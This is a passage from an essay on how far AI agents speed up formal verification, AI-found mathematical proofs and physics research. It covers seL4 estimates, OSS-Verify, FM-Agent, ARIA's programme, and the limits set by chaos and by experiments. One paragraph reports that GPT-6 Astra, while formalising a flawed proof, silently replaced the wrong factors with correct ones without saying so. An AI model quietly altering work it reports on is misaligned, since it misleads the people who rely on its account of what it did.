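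Other projects have no human comparison. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) reports that agents produced over 1,200 theorems about three real programs with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone autopilot. The bugs are good evidence that the work was useful, but the number of theorems is weaker evidence because the agents also chose what to prove. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel translated CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The fair comparison is with people doing the same translation, not with CompCert's twenty years of development, because the agents started from a finished compiler and proof.

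Agents have also changed what limits the speed of these projects. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a project in which a person chose each next step and Claude Code planned and carried it out. The agent's work, rather than the person's feedback, took up the overwhelming majority of the time. A faster agent would therefore shorten such a project almost in proportion, until the person became the bottleneck. Something similar may already be happening at Microsoft, where Son Ho, who works on the cryptographic library SymCrypt, says his team verifies code faster than it can write it.

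### seL4's twenty person-years again

seL4 took 20 person-years. The two most useful factors for estimating how much labour it would take a team starting today are 4 to 5, from the Move project, and 20 to 40, from Philipp's FrodoKEM comparison. Dividing all 20 person-years by the first factor gives four to five person-years, and dividing by the second gives half a person-year to one person-year.

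But people spent some of those 20 person-years writing specifications, deciding which lemmas were needed and building tools, and it is unclear how much AI would speed up that work. If it took a quarter of the total time and AI didn't help with it at all, then by Amdahl's law the project could become at most four times as fast.

| Factor saved | Applied to all 20 person-years | Applied to 15 of them, with the other 5 unchanged |
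|---|---|---|
| 4–5 (Move) | 4–5 person-years | 8–9 person-years |
| 20–40 (FrodoKEM) | 0.5–1 person-year | 5.4–5.8 person-years |

Reducing the proof effort by a further factor of five to eight saves only about three person-years in the last column. The quarter is a guess, and assuming that AI would be of no help with the rest is probably too pessimistic. On the other hand, FrodoKEM is a poor comparison for seL4, whose proof shows that the whole kernel behaves correctly. Move is a better one, but Sergey used AI models that were already out of date by the summer. A new seL4 would probably need between one and eight person-years, with the lower figures possible only if AI also helps with the specifications and the overall structure of the proof.

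The computing would be affordable. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) counts about 70,000 proof goals in seL4, or 140,000 including older versions. Another agent cost an average of $12.60 per test problem. At that rate, proving the seL4 goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million. If a person-year costs $200,000, the original 20 person-years cost $4 million. Kan and colleagues' results suggest a much lower cost for the agent. Theirs took 321 seconds per lemma on average. If seL4 theorems are about as hard as those in Iris, proving a dataset of about 29,000 would take 2,600 agent-hours, or about $60,000 at the $22.50 an hour from Anthropic's experiment.

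The fleet of 100,000 copies would have more than three agents for each of those theorems. If the division into lemmas was already right, it would finish when the hardest theorem was proved. But the proof assistant might then be too slow. In one part of seL4, checking a single step takes more than a minute. Lean's developers found that the time Lean needed to reason about a program grew faster than the program's length. They rebuilt the part responsible, and in their tests the time now grows in proportion to the length.

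They did this partly because they plan to work with Signal's makers and the Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark represents, to verify the messaging app's protocol and the code that implements it. They say a project that large would be too slow and painful without the faster checking. Signal's code is in everyday use, and nobody has a finished proof for the agents to copy, so the human hours this project takes would be much better evidence of how far AI speeds up verification than the hours spent reconstructing another existing library.

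## Choosing what to prove and trusting the result

When agents write the proofs, people still have to decide which statements are worth proving and check that the agents proved them. For example, a sorting routine that always returns an empty list satisfies a specification that only requires the output to be in order. Adding a line that requires the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but in larger programs a missing requirement can be much harder to notice.

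### One read is safe, two are not

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem Labs described OSS-Verify, a project in which Claude proves that open-source libraries (code that other programs call) don't crash. Nobody had written specifications for most of this code, so the project used fuzz harnesses instead. Fuzzing means running code on huge numbers of random inputs to see if it crashes, and a harness is the short program that passes each input to the library. OSS-Verify turns each harness into a theorem that the harness never crashes on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. Agents worked through 239 harnesses for 123 libraries and found hundreds of bugs.

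Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that a harness usually calls the library in only one way. They constructed a small example, a library that lets other programs open a block of data, read it in pieces and close it. Suppose the block holds 64 bytes and a program requests 40. The library returns the first 40 and records that it has reached position 40, which leaves 24. But a bug makes the library compare each request with the size of the whole block instead of the number of bytes left. If the program requests another 40 bytes, the library allows it because 40 is less than 64, and reads 16 bytes past the end of the block. This can crash the program or expose whatever lies next in memory.

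The harness for this library opens a block, reads once and closes it. At the first read, the remaining part is still the whole block, so the faulty comparison gives the right answer for every input. The proof is correct, but any ordinary program that reads twice can trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues propose harnesses that turn their input into an arbitrary sequence of library calls and skip any call the library forbids, such as reading after closing. A proof about such a harness would cover every program that follows the library's rules. They had agents build these harnesses for 29 of the 32 subjects with public OSS-Verify proofs. On average, the original harnesses called 22.1% of a library's functions, and the new ones called 89.3%. Ordinary testing with the new harnesses also revealed new bugs.

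They conclude that the bottleneck has shifted from how to prove to what to prove. Their results support only part of this, because they released the new harnesses as open challenges, without proofs. A prover can follow the code step by step for one fixed sequence of calls, but for arbitrary sequences it needs an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and stays true after every call. In the example, the invariant is that the position never passes the end of the block. A real library's invariant may involve many data structures, and somebody has to discover it. Better specifications can therefore make proofs harder, and the reported speed-ups in proof-writing may not carry over to these harder proofs.

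### What else a proof takes for granted

Even a valid proof of a good specification depends on other things being right.

| What the proof relies on | In OSS-Verify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | The harness never crashes | The code doesn't crash but gives a wrong answer |
| Assumptions about callers and hardware | Other programs use the library as the harness does, on a computer that matches the model | A program reads twice, or a processor has a fault |
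| The meaning of the code | A mathematical model of RISC-V machine instructions | The model differs from what the instructions really do |
| The checker | Rocq, and the software and computer it runs on | A bug lets a false proof through |

If all four hold, nobody needs to read the proofs, which typically run to about 600,000 lines of Rocq.

The third row is easy to overlook. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on securing critical software, points out that programming language standards are written in ordinary prose and can be ambiguous. The C standard, for example, doesn't define what happens when a signed integer grows too large for its storage, so different compilers can handle it differently. A proof about C code therefore depends on someone's mathematical interpretation of the standard. OSS-Verify avoids this problem by proving properties of the compiled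 program. But it compiles for RISC-V, a processor design that few laptops or phones use, and the proof doesn't strictly cover the same code compiled for another processor.

Because of these gaps, the prover could not detect some of the defects in the SPARK security software that agents wrote and verified. Dealing with them took known-answer tests (which compare a routine's output with published correct answers), trials with other software, and human review of the specifications. The proof for FrodoKEM, for instance, doesn't cover whether it computes the right key. Two computers running the same faulty code may even agree on the wrong key, and only a comparison with something outside that code would expose the error. Human-written specifications have errors too. The cyber-resilience essay cites a 2024 search that found ten specification bugs in real libraries, including an encryption library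 from Amazon Web Services.

Programs whose parts run at the same time are even harder to specify. Two parts with ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and three such parts in about 5.6 trillion. The essay says we lack frameworks even for reasoning properly about the properties we would want to verify in such systems, and that this is why the multicore version of seL4 remains unverified. As a general claim this is too strong, because Iris is a framework for this kind of reasoning, and Claude re-proved all the lemmas in its core. But verifying a whole concurrent operating system is still not routine, even with Iris, and the newest AI tools mostly avoid concurrency. OSS-Verify's model of Linux allows only one thread of execution, and Lim and colleagues leave concurrency to future work.

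### How far AI can write the specification

Lim and colleagues had agents build the harnesses from each library's code and documentation. The researchers then compared the harnesses with the documentation and did not have to rewrite any. They left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two encryption libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because the harnesses would have been too large for people to review properly. A guarantee would be especially valuable for both libraries, but more agents to write the specifications would not have helped, because the limit was the time people need to read them.

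The cyber-resilience essay cites limited data in which the length of a specification rises roughly in proportion to the length of the code, while the length of the proof rises with the square of the specification's length. A program ten times as long would need about ten times the specification and a hundred times the proof. If that holds, agents are taking over the fastest-growing part of the job by writing the proofs, which is very helpful for large programs, but people would still have about ten times as much specification to read.

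An AI that writes a specification by looking at the code is likely to copy the code's mistakes. *FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives an example from a C compiler that Anthropic built with Claude Code. One function checks whether a word is a C keyword. To save time, it immediately rejects words that don't begin with one of 16 characters, but "n" is not among them, so it rejects the keyword "nullptr". When Claude Code wrote a specification from this function, it included the faulty rejection as intended behaviour, so a proof that the function met the specification would have succeeded despite the bug.

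Ding and colleagues' system, FM-Agent, also uses information about how the rest of the program calls a function, along with outside knowledge such as the C standard. Its specification for the keyword function covered all the standard keywords, which exposed the bug. In systems of up to 143,000 lines, FM-Agent found 522 new bugs that the developers' tests had missed, taking at most two days per system.

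FM-Agent's specifications are in English, though, so a language model has to judge whether the code meets them. In a preliminary test, Claude Code correctly predicted the output of small functions in 438 of 444 cases. At that rate, if errors were independent, fifty predictions would all be right only about half the time. FM-Agent therefore reports a bug only once it has a test that triggers it. These tests make its bug reports believable, but FM-Agent cannot show that a program has no bugs left. It also handles only code that runs one step at a time.

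Coding agents wrote the systems that Ding and colleagues tested. If the same model writes a function, the code that calls it and the specification, all three may contain the same error about what is required. The best protection is to compare the result with something the model didn't write, such as a published standard, an older program that does the same job or a set of known correct answers. Compilers and encryption have plenty of these, but a new product may have almost none, in which case a person has to read the specification and decide whether it describes what they want.

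AI could ask the drone's designers whether a person who walks into a hovering drone counts as hit, and show them how each answer would change the way the drone flies. This might save most of the time it takes to write a specification. The designers would still have to choose, and they might need to consult the people the drone will fly over.

### ARIA's change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research for the British government, has already moved funding from AI that writes proofs to tools for specifying and checking. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, began with the approach of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The original plan included paying a team to develop specialised AI for this work.

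In November 2025, Dalrymple dropped that part shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon have many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. He also thought it more likely than not that he would choose none of the applicants.

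His successor, Ammann, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. The £18 million for specialised AI went to an open-source toolkit instead. She expects that as AI does more of the proving, trust in the results will rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme is therefore funding software that points out hidden assumptions and edge cases, so that a small team can check the work of a much larger number of AI agents.

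Ammann also wants to rebuild the software that stores and checks proofs, because it was designed for human users. Agents would work in parallel on their own copies of a shared database. The database would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, and it would recheck only what a change affected. Checking is already slow for parts of seL4, and without such a system, thousands of agents would spend much of their time waiting.

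ARIA's decision is a bet and doesn't show that the bottleneck has moved. But it does mean that people who strongly favour formal guarantees now agree with Dickson about which stages are hardest, although they are much more hopeful that better tools will speed those stages up. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its priorities have also shifted towards software, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration became a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. He favoured it partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology, which is also a reason to expect slower progress on models of the physical world.

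### Mathematics that outpaces its readers

In pure mathematics, people have often agreed on the exact statement long before anyone proves it, so checking an AI's proof can be very quick. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function closely tied to the prime numbers. It holds that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line.

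A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, and two independent tools confirmed that his theorem matched Mathlib's statement exactly. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Nobody had to read the 17 million lines. A drone maker could use the same checkers but has no statement that experts have already vetted.

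Many of OpenAI's published results have not had this kind of check. On 6 October 2026, the company released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that they came from about 4,000 problems and took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a result for about one in eleven problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation.

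The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction used in the other two. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but nobody could have read all 722 closely in a day, so the true share with errors is probably higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct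 or fixable. He worries most about the half or more that have no Lean proof, and expects some of those to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

A Lean proof may not settle whether the accompanying paper is right, either. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth external force can drive a fluid from rest to unlimited speed in finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof some 88 hours after the effort began, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean.

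Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written proof with the Lean code and found that they don't match. One estimate in the written proof uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest one in Lean needs five, which makes the Lean version weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

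They also show with school algebra how such a mismatch can arise. Suppose we want to prove that

$$x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1.$$

GPT-6 Astra was given a faulty proof that factors the left-hand side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This is wrong because at *x* = 0 the product is −1, while the left-hand side is 1. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model substituted the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without noting the change. It produced a valid proof, which Lean accepted, but the written argument was still wrong. Anyone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof therefore has to check that step separately.

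How much this slows things down depends on what people need the mathematics for. Someone who relies on a verified firewall needs the theorem to be true and can ignore the proof. Hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis became unconditional without anyone having to understand Alpöge's argument. But mathematicians also want to know why a result holds, partly because the reasons often help with the next problem. Alpöge says he released his proof before mastering the mathematics around it, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Tristan Buckmaster, his collaborator on an earlier result, told Scientific American that the AI's explanation of that proof was barely readable, and the two of them began rewriting it step by step. AI has probably sped up the discovery of theorems far more than people's understanding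 of them.

### When the model has to match the world

A proof checker that can compare two statements in Lean still can't check whether a world model matches the world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds therefore argues that proposals like that of Dalrymple and colleagues only shift the difficulty to showing that the world model is accurate enough. He likes formal verification and maintained Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing whether programs have the properties they should. But he would rather people spent their time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

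His main example is Tegmark and Omohundro's DNA synthesiser. He says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and quantum chemistry far beyond what anyone can do now. The thousand years is not a careful forecast, but he is right that nobody understands human biology well enough to write such a proof.

Defenders of formal guarantees can reply, as some of Dickson's readers did, that a narrow model is often enough. The model can also be inaccurate, as long as it errs on the safe side. The earlier drone needed 30.4 metres to stop instead of 16.4 when a tailwind halved its braking. If its designer assumes the weaker braking all the time, the proof holds in any wind that leaves at least that much braking, and nobody has to model the wind. But the drone must then react to people in an area 3.4 times as large, which could make it useless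 on a busy street. Somebody also has to find out how weak the braking can get.

Ammann's plan for ARIA includes several tools for this kind of caution. Where designers don't know an exact probability, they could use a range, and the guarantee would have to hold across all of it. A specification could limit how much the system raises the risk of harm compared with doing nothing, so it wouldn't have to rule out accidents that would happen anyway. While the system runs, a monitor could check whether observations still fit the model. If it detected that a drone was braking more weakly than its model allows, the drone could land before it came near anyone. A monitor would be much less useful for a DNA synthesiser if the first sign of trouble was people falling ill.

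The cautious version of the synthesiser refuses any sequence without an official signature, but officials still have to judge which sequences are dangerous. If they approve only those they already know to be harmless, researchers can't make anything new. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is hard to answer here, because the only clearly safe rule would make the machine useless for much of the work people want it for.

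For drones, his preference for threat modelling is less persuasive than it used to be. Skipping formal verification made sense when proofs took years of expert time. If agents can turn a finished threat model into a specification and prove that the controller meets it, formalising adds much less work. More experts could also model the drone sooner, but somebody would still have to fly it in strong winds to measure how well it brakes.

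## Physics: theory, computation and experiment

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson wrote that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like "complete symbolic rule sets". Omohundro replied that physics does have them, at least for ordinary conditions. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argued in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that we already know the physical laws underlying everyday life. These are general relativity and the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and every force except gravity.

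Carroll's argument rests on this being an effective field theory, which specifies the range of energies and interaction strengths in which it applies. Once experiments have confirmed such a theory in that range, we can expect it to keep working there. Omohundro put the upper end of the range at about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Breaking a chemical bond takes less than ten electronvolts, so undiscovered physics at higher energies should make no difference to chemistry.

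Carroll doesn't claim that anybody understands the higher levels, such as how a cell works. Later in his post, Dickson used a narrower phrase, doubting that AI would soon produce complete, "computationally-tractable" models of physics. Both men can be right, because we have the equations but can't solve them for a human body. *From digital hype to analogue reality* quotes Paul Dirac making the same two points in 1929. He thought the laws behind all of chemistry were completely known, but that they led to equations much too complicated to solve.

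One of Dickson's readers doubted that somebody who knew quantum field theory, but had never seen water freeze, could predict the unusual kinds of ice that form under pressure. Another replied that a computer with unlimited power, running the known laws of physics, would predict the freezing point correctly, but conceded that this probably doesn't help formal verification.

Laughlin and Pines, in *The Theory of Everything* (2000), stress that many large-scale properties of matter hardly depend on microscopic details. For example, sound travels through any crystal, whatever its atoms are. An engineer can similarly model a drone without quantum field theory, using Newton's laws and a few measured values for thrust and drag. Nobody has found a comparable shortcut for predicting what a new virus will do to a person.

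### A formula for gluons

Theoretical physicists mostly need time to think and calculate, so AI labour should help them more than other physicists. One of the best-documented cases began in January 2026, when Andrew Strominger of Harvard visited OpenAI. His former student Alex Lupsasca, who works there, had invited him to bring a hard problem. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), Strominger chose one that he, David Skinner and Alfredo Guevara were stuck on but understood well enough to state clearly.

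The problem concerned gluons, the particles that carry the force binding atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called a scattering amplitude. Each gluon has a positive or negative helicity, depending on how its spin is oriented relative to its motion. According to a textbook argument, if one gluon has negative helicity and all the others have positive helicity, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026) explain in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* that this argument relies on a convenient choice of reference direction. When the gluons' momenta line up in a particular way, that choice means dividing by zero, so the argument fails and the amplitude can be nonzero.

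The physicists had worked out the amplitudes by hand for up to six gluons, where the expression had 32 terms. The number of terms grows faster than exponentially, so they needed a simpler formula. ChatGPT had failed to find one in the spring of 2025, but GPT-5.2 Pro later simplified the expressions for the case in which one gluon decays into all the others. It found that the answer for *n* gluons was a product of *n* − 2 factors, so the six-gluon case needed only four, and it guessed that the pattern held for every *n*. An internal OpenAI model then spent 12 hours finding the same formula and proving it.

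The physicists checked the formula by hand using a standard method that builds amplitudes for many particles from those for fewer. They also confirmed that it behaves correctly as the energy of one gluon approaches zero. Checking the result and writing the paper took a week. If the internal model had taken no time, this last stage would have taken seven days instead of seven and a half.

It's impossible to say how much time the AI saved overall. Strominger thought his group might have found the trick the next day, or never. Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, accepted that the model had contributed something the human authors hadn't found. But the problem was well suited to AI, with worked examples to learn from and an exact test for any guess. Nima Arkani-Hamed, a physicist quoted in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), had long felt that computers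 might be able to automate the search for simple formulas of this kind.

The result is also far from any experiment, because the required alignment is possible only if the momenta are complex numbers or spacetime has two time dimensions. The suspicion that these amplitudes aren't always zero also predates the work. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites the work as confirming an earlier conjecture about where they can be nonzero.

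A follow-up on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, came out 19 days after OpenAI announced the gluon result. Given the gluon paper, GPT-5.2 Pro derived the corresponding graviton amplitudes and drafted a new paper. In *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), the five-graviton amplitude has 44 terms written in full, but in one region it reduces to a product of three factors. According to OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026), the physicists spent much of the time between the two papers checking derivations and writing up the results.

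In *Vibe physics*, Matthew Schwartz, another Harvard physicist, describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the debris from collisions between electrons and positrons (Schwartz, 2026). He wanted to correct the prediction at one point in the distribution of this debris where the standard approximations give nonsense. The work took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. He estimates that it would usually take a year, so the project went about 26 times as fast.

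That factor depends on Schwartz's estimate of how long such papers normally take and on his expertise. He picked a calculation he was confident he could do himself. The blog post *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026) summarises his view that Claude worked roughly like a second-year graduate student who never tires but needs close supervision. A thousand more copies of that model would have needed many more supervisors like Schwartz.

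### Fifty unpublished problems

Newer models need less help with the calculations themselves. In spring 2026, Suvrat Raju of the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru gave an AI model a problem he had solved but never published, so it couldn't have memorised the answer. The model got the problem wrong, but came close enough that he and a colleague began collecting similar problems from other physicists. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that each problem would take a top expert in the field about a day.

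In September, the leading models could solve about 60% of the problems. By the time the set was complete, GPT-6 Astra could solve nearly 90%, according to Kagan-Kans, or 49 of the 50, according to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026). These two figures may differ because of corrections to the answers. When Astra disagreed with the official solutions, several of the physicists rechecked their work and found small mistakes. The one problem it never solved was a kind of brain-teaser.

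Each problem cost less than $3 in computing. If a physicist costs $200,000 a year, a day's work costs $800, about 270 times as much. Jones's model suggests that when AI is this cheap, the share of a physicist's work it can do matters most. These problems are a narrow sample of that work, because Raju needed questions with clean answers that he could check, and somebody had already decided that each one was worth asking.

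Other physics tests have probably understated what the models can do. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) reports that physicists at Yale and elsewhere reviewed 250 answers marked wrong on six tests. Only 12 contained a real physics error. Most of the rest had been marked wrong because of faulty questions, ambiguous definitions or bad grading. After these problems were fixed, scores as low as 30% rose to as high as 94%. The highest score isn't directly comparable with the original, because the model had four attempts at each question in a reduced set.

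AI can therefore already do self-contained calculations at expert level, but physicists still have to check longer pieces of work. According to Sky News Arabia's *هل يحقق الذكاء الاصطناعي اختراقا في الفيزياء؟*, one researcher had ChatGPT and Claude choose a topic in high-energy physics and write a paper together. They finished a draft within hours, and people then spent weeks checking it. A commenter under the blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop*, who had used GPT Pro for months, found it quite good at physics but said it tended to guess the mathematics instead of working it out.

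There are also far more papers to check than before. Huxiu reports that high-energy theory submissions to the main preprint server are up about 30% on the previous year, when they had never grown by more than 8% in a year over the past 20 years. As with paper counts in general, this is poor evidence that physics itself is moving 30% faster.

Proof assistants can help where a physics problem is mathematical. OpenAI claims to have solved half of the Yang–Mills existence problem, which is to find a rigorous foundation for theories like that of gluons. Anthropic says Claude has solved an open problem about black holes. According to Huxiu, the companies checked these results with Lean or by independent recalculation, though critics say OpenAI exaggerated the importance of its own. These results, like OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, concern the consequences of equations physicists already have.

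Physicists currently have almost no way to tell whether an equation in quantum gravity describes nature, because the machines needed to observe the relevant effects are far beyond today's technology. AI could produce any number of consistent theories, but nobody would be able to choose between them. Agrawal and colleagues similarly contrast "data-rich biology" with "anomaly-sparse physics". AI is good at searching through possibilities when it has plenty of data to guide it, but fundamental physics has few observations that its current theories fail to explain.

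Raju thinks today's models also lack the taste to choose a question worth studying. Huxiu found no major physics discovery led by AI so far. A 26-fold speed-up of one calculation is believable, but theoretical physics as a whole has probably sped up much less. In areas without experiments, extra theorists may not help at all.

### More particles than a computer can hold

Most physicists who model real materials already have the equations and want to calculate numerical results from them. But an exact description of many quantum particles takes too much memory, and no amount of labour can remove that limit.

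A box divided into a grid with ten points in each direction has 1,000 points. In quantum mechanics, describing one particle in the box takes a number for each point, or 1,000 numbers. Describing two particles takes a number for every pair of positions, or a million. In general, *k* particles take 1,000ᵏ numbers, so multiplying computer memory by a thousand makes room for only one more particle. Ten particles on this very coarse grid already take 10³⁰ numbers, far more than all the computers in the world could store.

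Laughlin and Pines therefore put the limit for accurate solutions at about ten particles and wrote that no computer would ever break it. That may be too strong, since a quantum computer could in principle hold such states directly. But conventional computers have not got much further in the quarter-century since. According to *Multiconfigurational Study on the Contribution of the Nondynamical and Dynamical Correlation Energies*, direct solutions are still realistic only for the lightest atoms and a few two-atom molecules.

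Physicists and chemists get around the problem by calculating less. Density functional theory, for example, replaces the full description of all the electrons with their density at each point. On the grid above, that takes 1,000 numbers however many electrons there are. Walter Kohn, who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this theory, argued that the full description is not a legitimate scientific concept for more than about 1,000 electrons, as *Density Functionals of Chemical Bonding* recounts.

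This saving depends on an approximation, because one part of the formula for the electrons' energy has no known exact form that people can use in practice. AI labour could help a lot here, since a thousand workers can propose and test many more approximations than ten can. *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* describes how chemists already use AI to improve approximations, both in density functional theory and in methods based on random sampling.

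But workers need something to test an approximation against. Laughlin and Pines call these methods "art keyed to experiment" and warn that they are least reliable where measurements are scarce and the behaviour has no precedent. Their example is high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures unusually high for superconductors. In 2000 they wrote that no physics problem of their time had received more attention or yielded less concrete success. They thought a theorist who had the exact equation but no experimental results could not work out the rules these materials follow.

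If they are right, many AI theorists in the same position would fail too. They may be too pessimistic, since nobody has put 100,000 experts on one such problem, and the work of a few thousand people is weaker evidence of what that many could do. Anyone funding many AI theorists would still be wise to spend some of the money on measurements.

### Errors that double every two days

Even with a good approximation and a fast computer, some forecasts fail because of chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow exponentially. Suppose a weather forecast starts with an error *e* in its measurements, the error doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless when it reaches *E*. The forecast then lasts for

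$$t = 2\log_2\frac{E}{e} \text{ days}.$$

If meteorologists make their measurements ten times more accurate, *e* falls to a tenth of its old value and the forecast lasts 2 log₂ 10, or about 6.6, days longer. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so a thousandfold improvement adds only about 20 days.

This formula suggests that people could still forecast as far ahead as they liked if they kept improving their measurements. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the real atmosphere may be worse than that, because errors in small swirls of air grow faster than errors in large ones. In a standard approximation for turbulence, a swirl half as wide evolves in 0.63 times as long. Suppose an error takes five days to spread through the largest weather systems, 0.63 × 5 days to reach them from swirls half their width, and so on down. Even if meteorologists could measure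 arbitrarily small swirls, the forecast would last only

$$5\,(1 + 0.63 + 0.63^2 + \dots) = \frac{5}{1 - 0.63} \approx 13.5 \text{ days}.$$

The first three terms add up to about ten days, and all the smaller swirls together add less than three and a half days. The five-day figure is only an illustration, but meteorologists often put the real limit for forecasting day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

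AI labour could help design better weather satellites, but it can't change this calculation. Many uses, though, don't require an exact forecast. Climate scientists study averages, which chaos affects much less, and the drone's designer needs only an upper limit on gust strength.

### Forty years of weather

Within these limits, AI has already improved weather forecasting a great deal. Conventional forecasts divide the atmosphere into boxes and solve approximate equations for the air in each. GenCast, which Google DeepMind published in December 2024, was trained on past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state from earlier ones. It produces many possible forecasts from the same starting conditions, so a forecaster can see how likely each outcome is. A single 15-day forecast takes about eight minutes on one specialised chip, while the conventional equivalent takes hours on a supercomputer.

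DeepMind compared its AI model GenCast with the leading conventional system, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on the weather of 2019. GenCast was more accurate on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. The European centre has run its own AI model alongside its conventional one since February 2025, and reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures.

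GenCast's training data covered 1979 to 2018 and came from a reconstruction of past weather, which the European centre made by combining old observations with a physical simulation. Duraisamy cites his collaborator Karen Willcox's point that AI forecasting was possible only because people had spent more than 50 years developing simulators and ways to feed them data from many sensors. GenCast also needs the current state of the atmosphere as input, which forecasters still usually estimate with conventional methods.

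The final step therefore took only a small team, but it relied on decades of measurements and modelling. AI workers could quickly build similar emulators (learned models that imitate a slower simulation or a natural process) wherever a similar record of measurements exists. They could also train an emulator on simulations, which need no satellites, but it would reproduce the simulation's mistakes. Where neither a record nor a good simulation exists, the workers would have to wait for one.

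Some problems have no clear definition of success. Duraisamy says this is true of turbulence, which he works on. Weather forecasts, by contrast, can be checked against the next day's weather, so a thousand workers can each try a different model and keep the best one. If researchers disagree about what a good model should do, extra workers will produce many models without an agreed way to choose between them.

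### Waiting for machines

Physics experiments range from equipment that fits on a table to machines that take decades to build. The largest include the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, and ITER, an international fusion reactor under construction in France. Their schedules show which steps AI labour would have to speed up.

| Stage | Planned dates | What mainly sets the pace | Where AI labour could help |
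|---|---|---|---|
| Collider upgrade | Mid-2026 to mid-2030 | Replacing magnets and detector parts underground | Planning the work, finding faults |
| Collider data taking | 2030 to 2041 | The number of collisions per second | Choosing which collisions to keep, better analysis |
| ITER assembly | Until 2034 | Manufacturing, repairing and welding huge parts | Planning, design changes |
| ITER's route to full fusion fuel | 2034 to 2039 | Testing and further installation in stages | Simulating and controlling the plasma |

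The collider dates come from the schedule CERN announced in late 2024, and the ITER dates from the plan ITER's managers presented that year. Both could slip, as earlier plans did. ITER was once due to start operating in 2025 and to use its full fusion fuel, deuterium and tritium, in 2035. The pandemic, reactor vessel parts with the wrong dimensions, and corrosion cracks in cooling pipes all contributed to the delay. Better software might have caught some of the defects sooner, but workers would still have had to repair them.

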